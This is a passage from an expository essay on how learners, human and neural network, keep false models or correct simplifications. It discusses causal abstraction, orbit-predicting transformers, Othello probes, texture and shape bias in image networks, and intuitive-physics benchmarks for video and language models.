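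Grokking is the clearest case of a better model that is harder to learn. The general method takes longer to learn, so the network memorises in the meantime, but with enough examples memorising only delays the general method. In Go, a network has to keep track of which stones it has already visited to count correctly, which takes more of its capacity. Difficulty doesn't explain the bird networks' reliance on the background, because they had already learned to recognise birds and still gave the background too much weight.

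There the old model survived beside the new one. The timed statements suggest that the same happens in people, though the delay has other possible explanations. In grokking, by contrast, weight decay penalises the memorised solution, so training gradually weakens it. People may face no comparable pressure to give up an old belief, especially one that still works in daily life. For example, someone packing a suitcase can think of air as empty space without any trouble.

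The inequality leaves out that a learner can also keep a false model by adding exceptions to it. Networks do this when they memorise the training examples on which a shortcut fails, and KataGo seems to have done it with each new kind of loop. Kempton's Bill did it when he explained his parents' furnace by supposing that some heating systems were more sophisticated. If each exception takes effort *k* to add and the learner has met *m* different kinds of failure, adding exceptions takes less effort than replacing the model as long as *m* · *k* is less than *K*. A learner can therefore meet the same kind of failure thousands of times, with large losses, and still need only one more exception.

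More pressure of the same kind may then achieve little, while more varied pressure could make the general rule simpler to represent than a long list of exceptions. Varied pressure is hard to arrange in Go, because an adversary that already wins with one loop is not pushed to find others. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computing, or training against a varied population of opponents. If KataGo has only been adding exceptions, then training on enough different loops should lead it to judge even new kinds correctly, much as a network that has grokked addition can do new sums.

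## How to tell a false model from a correct simplification

A criterion for telling a false model from a correct simplification has to cover unfamiliar cases, because both can give right answers on familiar ones. Newtonian mechanics, a correct simplification, and fading impetus, a false model, both correctly predict where a shoved box will stop on a carpet. Similarly, KataGo could judge familiar loops correctly whether it has learned to judge loops in general or has only added exceptions.

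### Two routes to one prediction

Causal abstraction, a theory of how detailed and simple causal models relate, offers such a criterion. Suppose we have both a detailed model of a system and a simple one. We can run the detailed model and then simplify its result. Or we can simplify the starting situation and then run the simple model. If the simple model is right, both routes give the same answer. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined an exact version of this in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, added a tolerance:

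*d*( τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)), *H*(*u*′, *i*′) ) ≤ α

Here *L* is the detailed model and *H* is the simple one. The starting situation is *u*, the intervention is *i*, and *u*′ and *i*′ are their simplified versions. The function τ simplifies the detailed model's result, *d* measures how far that is from the simple model's result, and α is the tolerance. The inequality must hold for every situation in the stated range and every allowed intervention.

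A detailed model of a gas in a cylinder follows every molecule, while the ideal gas law is a simpler model that relates pressure, volume and temperature. If someone halves the volume and keeps the temperature steady, the law predicts that the pressure doubles. Calculating the pressure from the detailed model should give nearly the same figure.

The criterion covers only "allowed" interventions because some make no sense in the simple model. For example, changing the temperature of the gas while holding its pressure and volume fixed has no clear meaning. Other interventions are possible but bizarre, such as bringing a room to an average of 70 degrees Fahrenheit by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A simple model of room temperature would then predict badly. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller weight interventions by how likely they are, so such cases get little weight.

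The modeller also chooses the distance measure, so a simplification can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the simple model adds only multiples of ten. For 27 + 38, it rounds both numbers down and gets 20 + 30 = 50, while the true sum, 65, rounds down to 60. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. The average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. With a tolerance of 5, the model passes on average error but fails on worst-case error.

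### A puck on the floor and on ice

Suppose a puck starts across a floor at 2 metres per second, and the floor slows it at a rate proportional to its speed. If the drag *k* is 0.5 per second, the puck's speed after *t* seconds is 2e^(−*kt*), and the total distance it travels is

starting speed / *k* = 2 / 0.5 = 4 metres

Someone who believes in fading impetus could watch many such slides and conclude that impetus fades at 0.5 per second. On this floor the belief works perfectly, even for an intervention such as a harder push. It correctly predicts that the puck, pushed at 3 metres per second, will slide 6 metres.

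On ice, where the drag is 0.02 per second, the puck travels 2 / 0.02 = 100 metres. If impetus fades by its own nature, the surface makes no difference, and the prediction is still 4 metres. In Newton's physics the surface causes the slowing, so a new surface needs a new value for the drag. We can measure the drag before the puck stops. If the puck slows from 2 to 1.64 metres per second in the first ten seconds, the drag must be about 0.02 per second, and the law predicts the rest of the slide.

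A believer in impetus could also let the rate of fading depend on the surface. This version would be close to Buridan's theory, in which impetus lasts until something opposes it, and would predict the puck's path as well as Newton's law does. We would need a different experiment, such as the curved tube, to tell it apart from Newton's law.

The rule "impetus fades at 0.5 per second" is a correct simplification if its stated range is this one floor, but it is false as a belief about moving things in general. The drag law has a limited range too, because dry friction slows an object at a nearly constant rate, whatever its speed. If friction reduced the puck's speed by 0.5 metres per second every second, a puck that started at 2 metres per second would stop after 4 metres, just as the drag law predicts. A puck that started at 4 metres per second would stop after 16 metres, whereas the drag law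 predicts 8. Someone who always pushed the puck at 2 metres per second and measured only where it stopped could not tell which law was right.

### Simplifying must itself be simple

Someone could still make the 4-metre prediction come out right by measuring distances on ice in units of 25 metres. The two routes would then agree, but only because the units were chosen to cancel the error. So τ has to be simple, like the functions that read off the robot vacuum's floor plan.

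Researchers meet this problem when they use causal abstraction to ask which algorithm a neural network follows, with the network as the detailed model and the algorithm as the simple one. They can intervene by copying part of the network's internal activity from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map τ may be arbitrarily complicated. They also got a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and networks with random parameters, which can't do the task.

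The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which add up weighted activity, but this assumes a lot about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers think allowing any linear map is too permissive and others think the restriction to linear maps is unnecessary.

A simplification also assumes that the details it omits don't matter, which we can test by changing them. For example, repainting the puck should not change how far it slides. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty ways of scoring simple models on ten systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a computer processor. Only scores based on interventions reliably separated right models from wrong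 ones, and only when the interventions also changed the omitted details. Scores based on fit to observations, compression or readable internal activity were useful hints at best. This result partly reflects the test cases, because the researchers designed several wrong models to match the right ones in ordinary observations. But a false model that has lasted a long time is likely to match ordinary observations too.

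Rare errors take many tests to find. If a model is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95 per cent chance of catching it takes about 3/*p* tests. Méloux and colleagues confirmed that the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/*p*, and found that it didn't depend on the size of the network. In Go, for example, large loops whose survival is in doubt are so rare that a tester would need at least 3,000 random games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

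### Three tests that need no detailed model

We seldom have a complete, detailed model to compare with, particularly when the simple model is in someone's head. A more practical test is whether the same rule holds in different environments. The fixed fading rate fails when the puck reaches the ice. The environments have to differ in the respect that matters, though. Testing on ten wooden floors would not expose the error, and testing in ten hospitals that all treat collapsed lungs with a tube would not expose a network that detects the condition by the tube. The test can also be too strict, because a rule meant only for one floor would still fail it on ice.

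Another test compares total description length, which counts both the rule and a list of its errors. Suppose the rule with one fading rate takes 100 bits to write down, a rule with a separate drag for each surface takes 130, and each wrong prediction takes 12 bits to correct. If a record contains two slides on ice, and the fading rule gets both wrong, it needs 124 bits and is still shorter. With three such slides it needs 136 bits, and the drag rule becomes the better description. This gives a precise reason to count many special exceptions against a theory.

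But the false rule is shorter whenever the data contain few enough exceptions, so the test's result depends on what someone happened to observe. Also, no general procedure can find the shortest description of a set of data. Several of the scores that Méloux and colleagues found unreliable balance fit against complexity in this way.

A transfer test gives the learner a new task that depends on the same facts. Someone who knows only how far pucks slide on a floor can't work out how hard to push one to keep it moving at a steady 2 metres per second. Newton's law gives the force for a 0.2-kilogram puck with a drag of 0.5 per second as 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 newtons. But a learner may succeed at the new task only because it learned from the new examples, and it may have the right model but fail to apply it. Both problems arise in a dispute over whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets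 has learned the law of gravity.

### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also acts on everything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn about this force.

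Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. This gave 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position in a sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999).

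The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on a larger set of simulated systems and looked for the law behind its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three didn't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and speeds and copied the force from the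 most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions produced Newton's law in all five samples.

All five samples came from the same retrained network. Its predictions may have followed no short formula, so the search returned whichever formula best fit each sample. This explanation is simpler than the one given by Vafa and colleagues, who write that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

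The comparison also put the network at somewhat of a disadvantage. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. The researchers allowed for this by including the true force at two points of each test orbit in the training data, but the network still had to infer information that the comparison method already had. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should have made the task easier, and again got a nonsensical law.

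Three chatbots from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attempted a smaller version of the task. Each received an orbit with the force at 10 of 450 points and had to fill in the rest, with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was surely in the training text of all three, so these results suggest that a learner can have the right law available and not apply it.

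### The inductive bias probe

The force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They give a network very few examples of a new task and look at how it generalizes from them. If the network has learned a particular world model, its generalizations should fit that model.

For Othello, the world model is the board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They then recorded its answers for other sequences, and repeated the process 100 times with new labels. Since the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board, they could calculate two scores:

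R-IB = chance of the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board

D-IB = 1 − chance of the same answer for two sequences that lead to different boards

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer when the board state is the same, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers when the states differ. Both are necessary because a network that always answers "1" gets a perfect score on R-IB and zero on D-IB. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

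The table compares a transformer trained to predict Othello moves with one that started from random parameters. The last column shows how well each then learned the new task of saying which colour has more discs on the board.

| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Correct on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

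The trained network's top choice of move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet by the probe's measure, learning the game had not helped it treat identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart. One reason seems to be that the network tended to treat different boards as alike when they had the same legal next moves. Its D-IB, the score for telling boards apart, was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones.

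The set of legal moves is a correct simplification of the board if the only task is to choose one legal move. It fails the two-route criterion for longer games, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later. A network that stays accurate throughout a game must therefore keep more information, and the results on counting discs suggest that it does. The probe seems to measure which distinctions a network uses most readily when it has only 100 examples, and it can miss others the network has learned. Better scores on the probe went with better results on new tasks, but the evidence is limited because it covers only five types of network.

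### Did the test damage the model?

The probe involves retraining the network, which may destroy the knowledge that researchers are looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and found that, during retraining, the network's later layers discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and came to rely on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five absurd formulas contained only masses.

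Internò and colleagues recommend leaving the network unchanged and training only a linear readout of its internal activity. With this method they recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance, even for orbits unlike those in training. They also showed that retraining can hide a network's failure to learn the dynamics. On simulated supernovas, networks that had failed still scored well after retraining, presumably because they learned the answer during the test.

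But as with the Othello probes, reading a quantity out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random parameters passed a threshold that the researchers had previously taken as a sign of learned physics. They therefore also altered the quantity inside the network, as the Othello researchers had done.

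### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted that Vafa's network had not learned Newton's law and first blamed the way it received positions. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. Before training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more related than intervals at opposite ends of the solar system, and even after training it represented space only roughly. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance without a good representation of distance.

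Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use, and trained linear readouts for the shape and direction of the ellipse and for the gravitational force. The table shows the best R² for each.

| Context | Ellipse | Force |
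|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The long-context network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler might have done. The short-context network seems to calculate the force and take one step at a time, as Newton's laws suggest.

Two positions are enough for this because they give the planet's place and velocity. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the pull of gravity there equal to 1, and the network receives its position every 0.2 units of time. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would move by the same amount again and reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 toward the sun, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199). This agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

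Yet the network with the long context predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. If each position is off by about 0.01, extending a straight line through the last two gives a next position that is off by about 0.022, and later steps add to the error. When an ellipse is fitted to 100 positions, most of the errors cancel out. So someone who judged the networks by their predictions would have chosen the one that fits ellipses.

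An R² of 0.9 is fairly high, so each network evidently contained much information about the other's quantities. Given the strength of the sun's gravity, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and its position alone determines the force per unit of mass. The readouts therefore show which quantities are easiest to read from each network, but they don't establish that one network can only fit curves while the other has discovered a cause.

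### Is the ellipse model false?

The ellipse model is a correct simplification for predicting the orbit of an undisturbed planet because it passes the two-route test. We can calculate the force step by step for a year and then describe the resulting path as an ellipse, or describe the path as an ellipse at the start and move the planet along it. Both routes give the same answer, even if the planet starts at a different place or speed, as long as it still orbits the sun.

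If an impact knocked the planet onto a new orbit, a network that fits an ellipse to its last 100 positions would go wrong, because it would be combining points from two different ellipses. In Liu's units, 100 positions cover about three trips round a circle of radius 1, so the old points would take that long to drop out. A network could learn to ignore them, but training on undisturbed orbits wouldn't reward that. The network that uses two positions should recover almost immediately.

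Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed and would leave on a parabola. The ellipse model cannot describe that path. The network that calculates forces would also fail, because every sun in its training data had the same mass. The two positions it takes as input contain no information about how strongly the sun pulls, so it would keep applying the old force and predict that the planet keeps circling. It fitted Newton's law to only one solar mass, much as the believer in impetus fitted a rate of fading to only one floor.

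Liu's remedy would not work unchanged on Vafa's data because the suns had different masses. A network would need at least three positions to estimate the pull.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that learned the mechanism would work in situations far outside its training, but they did not test this. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) gives some evidence from other physical systems. Networks without built-in physical structure often failed when the researchers changed physical parameters, while a network with some general structure, such as separate parts for storing and losing energy, transferred much better. Models seem to transfer better when they represent each thing that may change as a separate quantity, as Newton's law does with the mass of the sun.

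Kepler's model treats planetary orbits as ellipses, which is only approximately right because planets pull on one another. Someone who used only this model could record the irregularities in Uranus's orbit as exceptions but couldn't explain them. Using Newton's law of gravitation, astronomers in the 1840s attributed the irregularities to the pull of an unknown planet, and they found Neptune close to its calculated position.

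### Real patterns and useful falsehoods

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete listing of the data. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. An arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. We can predict where it will be in 400 steps by moving it 100 squares diagonally, without computing each cell. The prediction is exactly right unless the glider runs into something.

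By this standard, Kepler's ellipses are real patterns. Dennett also accepted that two people could find different real patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and that there might be no fact about which was right. This fits the two orbit networks fairly well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about two networks that predict the position of Mars, only one of which has the geometry of an ellipse built in. The other still follows real patterns and so meets a minimal condition for understanding, but it gives no way to get from the observed angles to the shape of the orbit.

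One objection to Dennett's standard is that it admits too much. The rule "pushed things slow down and stop" makes a record of daily life much shorter, and "grass means cow" does the same for the labels of a photo collection, so both count as real patterns in those data. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross later required that a real pattern also support predictions beyond the cases already observed. But the grass rule predicts the labels of new photographs taken on pastures, so we still have to say which new cases count.

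Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that science is full of "felicitous falsehoods", which are untrue but help us understand. The ideal gas law, for example, describes molecules that have no size and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature. For Elgin, a model is true enough if its departures from the truth don't matter for the purpose at hand.

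Some philosophers reply that the understanding comes from something true. On Michael Strevens's account, we give the molecules no size to convey that their size makes no difference to the behaviour we want to explain. An advantage of this account is that we can test that claim by changing the size of the molecules in a simulation and seeing whether the pressure changes.

Another worry is that nearly any false model is accurate enough for some purpose. The valve theory of thermostats is a good guide to saving fuel but a bad one to warming a cold house quickly. The ideal gas law also fails in some cases, but physicists know roughly when, such as when a gas is close to condensing. Kempton's Bill didn't know that the valve theory had limits. Whether a model is a useful falsehood or a mistake therefore depends partly on whether its user knows where it fails. A network trained only on undisturbed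 orbits has no data from which to learn where its model fails.

### One circle, two laws

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives a case in which no amount of familiar data would help. Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1. The force on it could be gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or a spring-like force, which strengthens with distance. If the two forces are equally strong at a distance of 1, the planet follows the same circle at the same speed under either law. A learner could observe it for a billion years, predict its motion perfectly and compress the record as far as possible, and still have no evidence about which law is true.

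The two laws give different predictions once someone holds the planet still at a distance of 2 and lets go. The spring pulls with a force of 2 and gravity with 0.25. After one unit of time, the planet would be at a distance of about 1.08 under the spring law and 1.87 under gravity.

Elongated orbits would also distinguish these two laws, because a spring puts the sun at the centre of the ellipse and gravity puts it at a focus. But other laws would fit the elongated orbits too, including one that matches gravity out to the farthest planet in the data and differs beyond it. For any set of observed cases, we can write down two models that make the same predictions for all of them and different predictions for some other case. Accuracy on familiar data therefore can't show that a model is right beyond that data, or where it stops being right.

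Researchers can create an unfamiliar case and see what a network predicts, but they still need to know what would really happen. Vafa and Liu knew this because they had written the simulations. Astronomers can't hold a planet still and let it go, but they can observe something similar in some comets, which start very far from the sun, where they hardly move, and fall almost straight toward it.

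## Are human and machine errors of the same kind?

Unfamiliar cases can also help show whether people and networks make mistakes for the same reason. If both keep the easiest rule that fits their experience, they should make similar mistakes after learning the same task. The closest comparisons come from object recognition, where researchers can test both on the same pictures.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

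In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people for 0.3 seconds each, and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

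Texture works well as a shortcut on ImageNet. A network limited to patches nine pixels wide, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images relied on shape 81 per cent of the time, which suggests that the original preference for texture came largely from the data.

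Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test exaggerated the difference. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more of it to use, and it often included pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The background texture seems to matter a good deal, since *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it raised networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

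Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the whole object but leaves many of its parts intact, while a six-by-six grid breaks up the parts too. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the undamaged pictures.

| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
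|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older network differed most from people when the fine shuffle broke up the parts of objects. Modern training closed much of that gap without changing the architecture, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came very close to people. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because modern training often covers or alters parts of pictures in ways similar to the shuffle.

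*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still go mainly by texture when shape and texture conflict, and that adding language to their training moves them toward shape. This is compatible with the table, because a conflict shows which cue determines the network's answer, while damaging a cue shows whether the network can do without it. A network could recognise a cat from its shape alone and still answer "elephant" when that shape is covered in elephant skin.

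### People who missed the better clue

Even if people and networks behave alike on such pictures, they may do so for different reasons. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this by teaching people and ResNet-50 to sort unfamiliar figures, made of coloured patches arranged in segments, into five categories. In the main experiments, some feature other than shape, such as the colour of one segment, identified the category in every training picture. The overall shape identified it in only 80 per cent of them, and the rest had no coherent shape. Someone who went by shape and guessed the rest would therefore be right 84 per cent of the time in training, but could always be right by using the other feature.

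People went by shape anyway. In three of the four experiments, they scored between 18 and 24 per cent on test pictures that had only the other, more predictive feature, where guessing would give 20. ResNet-50 relied almost entirely on that feature, even when it had first trained on the repainted photographs and the researchers retrained only its last layer. Adjusting one layer was enough to change which feature the network used, as it was with the bird pictures.

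When the researchers removed shape, people still scored at chance if the clue was the colour of one segment, or the place and colour of one patch. Shape was therefore not simply distracting them from the better clue. Telling people which feature to look for, showing each picture for three seconds instead of one and offering a larger bonus did not help. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloaded people's working memory, because they had to extract several colours from each figure and remember which one went with which category. ResNet-50 has no such limit and learned all the features.

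In the fourth experiment, the clue was the colour of the whole figure, and many people used it. When colour and shape predicted equally well, 13 of 25 people used colour. When colour predicted better, 18 of another 25 did, though with so few people the increase could be due to chance.

The network also lost its earlier preference for shape as soon as new data favoured something else, while people kept theirs. Both tendencies can cause errors. A learner that quickly adopts any predictive feature is likely to pick up shortcuts such as the hospital markings on X-rays. Continuing to look for shape may prevent this, but the learner will then miss other features that matter.

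### Impossible videos

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives people and models the same physics task, which is to judge whether a short computer-generated video is physically possible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick stands in the way, the ball should hit it and change direction. Otherwise it should roll straight on. Each motion appears once with the brick and once without, so whether a video is possible can't be judged from the brick or the motion alone.

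People answered correctly on 96.4 per cent of the videos overall, and on 92.4 per cent of a harder set whose answers the researchers kept private. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 and 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The human score comes from a majority vote among three people. If their mistakes were independent, each person would have been correct roughly 89 per cent of the time, which is still far better than the models.

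All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well today's best models would do. But they do show that success on one test may not carry over to a similar one. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3 per cent on the original IntPhys, which had simpler scenes, but only 53.8 per cent on the new one.

The video-prediction networks may have done badly partly because of how they were scored. The researchers counted an answer as right if the network's average prediction error was higher for the impossible video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) warns that such an average can reflect differences elsewhere in the scene rather than the impossible event.

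In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) left several video networks unchanged and trained separate readouts of their internal activity. A readout succeeded on a scene if it rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which random ratings would do in one scene out of six. The best readout succeeded on 73.9 per cent of scenes, so the network contained much more information about physical possibility than its prediction errors had shown.

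A similar gap exists in models that combine vision and language. Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) found in *Pixels to Principles* that the image-processing part of the model could distinguish possible from impossible events in an easier set of videos, but the part that produces the answer made little use of this. On IntPhys 2, neither part held usable information. The result on the easier videos resembles that of the students who placed a bucket well and then drew the ball's path badly. But a readout learns from labelled examples, so it may learn part of the distinction itself, whereas the students could already place the bucket.

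### Copying the nearest case

Video generators show more directly how a network predicts objects will move, because they produce the motion themselves. Kang and colleagues (2024) trained generators on simulated balls and found that, for unfamiliar motions, the generators copied the most similar training case instead of following a general law. Similarity depended most on colour, then on size, speed and shape.

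People may also rely on similar cases, as the hose experiment suggested, but they seem to match them on different properties than machines do. People can let an irrelevant property affect their predictions, as when they accept impossibly fast falls for wooden spheres, but weight at least affects how hard an object is to move, whereas a ball's colour has nothing to do with its motion.

Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, tested 12 video generators on pairs of videos that looked alike, one physically possible and one impossible. They added noise to both videos and measured how well each generator could predict that noise, which indicates how probable each video is under that model. The best generator rated the impossible video as more probable in 43.6 per cent of pairs. Larger models tended to do better, but performance varied with the type of scene. The best generator was wrong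 on 21.7 per cent of pairs showing a swinging pendulum and 77.1 per cent of pairs showing a waving cloth.

Random noise can't explain errors this much more common than chance. The generator may model cloth incorrectly, or the impossible videos may be easier to clean up, in which case the score would be weak evidence of how it models physics.

Newer video generators still make physical mistakes. *PhyGround* (2026) includes videos from several of them, including Google's Veo 3.1, that every annotator agreed broke a physical law. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), whose tests include Kang's simulated data, argues that generators can contain more information about physics than their videos show.

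### Knowing the textbook answer

It is harder to tell whether a language model uses impetus physics, because its training text contains both the mistake and the correction. The Force Concept Inventory is decades old, and many textbooks solve the tube problem. A model may therefore only be repeating its training text, whether it gives the textbooks' straight path or the curve that many people wrongly predict.

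A better test would change the problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. If the table slopes, gravity will bend the ball's path downhill, unless the ball leaves the tube heading directly up or down the slope. Someone who understands the original problem can work this out, but a model that has only learned "the ball goes straight" will get it wrong. Someone who believes in impetus will also predict a curve, but one that bends the same way as the tube, so the experimenter should tilt the table to bend the true path the other way.

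The three chatbots' poor results with the forces on a planet suggest that a model may not apply the right law even when it can state it. Similarly, some students pass a physics exam and still draw an upward force on the coin.

### Learning by moving blocks

Children can push things and see what happens, while most networks learn physics from text and recordings. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They showed the model Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of simulated block towers with one block out of place. In one version of the training, the model tried different moves and received a reward based on how central the block ended up and whether the tower was stable. In the other, it learned from examples of the best move.

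The model learned to slide the top block back over the tower, earning an average reward of almost exactly 20, the maximum, whether it was trained by trial and error or from examples. The researchers then put the block on the floor beside the tower and tested whether the same model could move it sideways to the centre, which requires the same judgement over a larger distance. The average reward fell to −0.15 after trial and error and −0.26 after learning from examples.

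Models trained to judge whether a tower was stable did little better on photographs of real wooden blocks. They were right 60 per cent of the time after learning by trial and error and 59 per cent after learning from examples, both below the human average. Some learning did seem to carry over, as an older model that had practised moving the top block learned to judge stability in fewer steps than one that hadn't.

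These results count against the idea that trial and error is enough, but they are weaker evidence about the kind of interaction children have. In the main experiments, the model named a distance and received a score, but never saw the tower afterwards. In another experiment, it saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing a third. It learned that task too, but could not then do the version with a single picture. All the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and training changed only small components added to them.

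We would also expect this failure from the theorems about agents. A model that only has to move one kind of block over a limited range can succeed without learning anything general about blocks. Similarly, people can lack a general understanding of curved tubes because the tubes hardly matter in everyday tasks.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether networks would do better if trained on what children see. A V-JEPA network trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, no better than guessing. A larger one trained on more than 1.7 million hours of other video scored 52 per cent. So neither a child's view nor far more data was enough to do well on the test. But 472 hours is only about six weeks of waking life for one child, and the recordings leave out what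 the children felt and were trying to do.

### Right once, wrong the next time

Today's best models seldom fail easy questions on a single try, but they fail more often when they have to be right consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

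Some of this drop is unavoidable. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four answers right only 89 per cent of the time. People make occasional errors too, so a fair comparison would require the same person to answer all the variants several times. The researchers also started from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

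Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on school maths problems. The median model solved 93.8 per cent of them as originally worded, but on about a fifth of the problems it was right with some wordings and wrong with others. Similarly, the knowledge-in-pieces view predicts that people's answers will change with features of a problem that shouldn't matter.

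Most of the errors that strong models still make involve seeing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 per cent of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined the mistakes of 24 models on everyday visual tasks and attributed 53 per cent to misreading what was in the picture, 41 per cent to missing something the picture only implied, and 5 per cent to faulty logic.

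The models apparently share habits about what to look for, much as people share a habit of looking for shape. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, typically 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason. Noise should make different models fail in different ways, so these errors seem only superficially like the ones in the noisy Newton account, in which people reason soundly from poor inputs.

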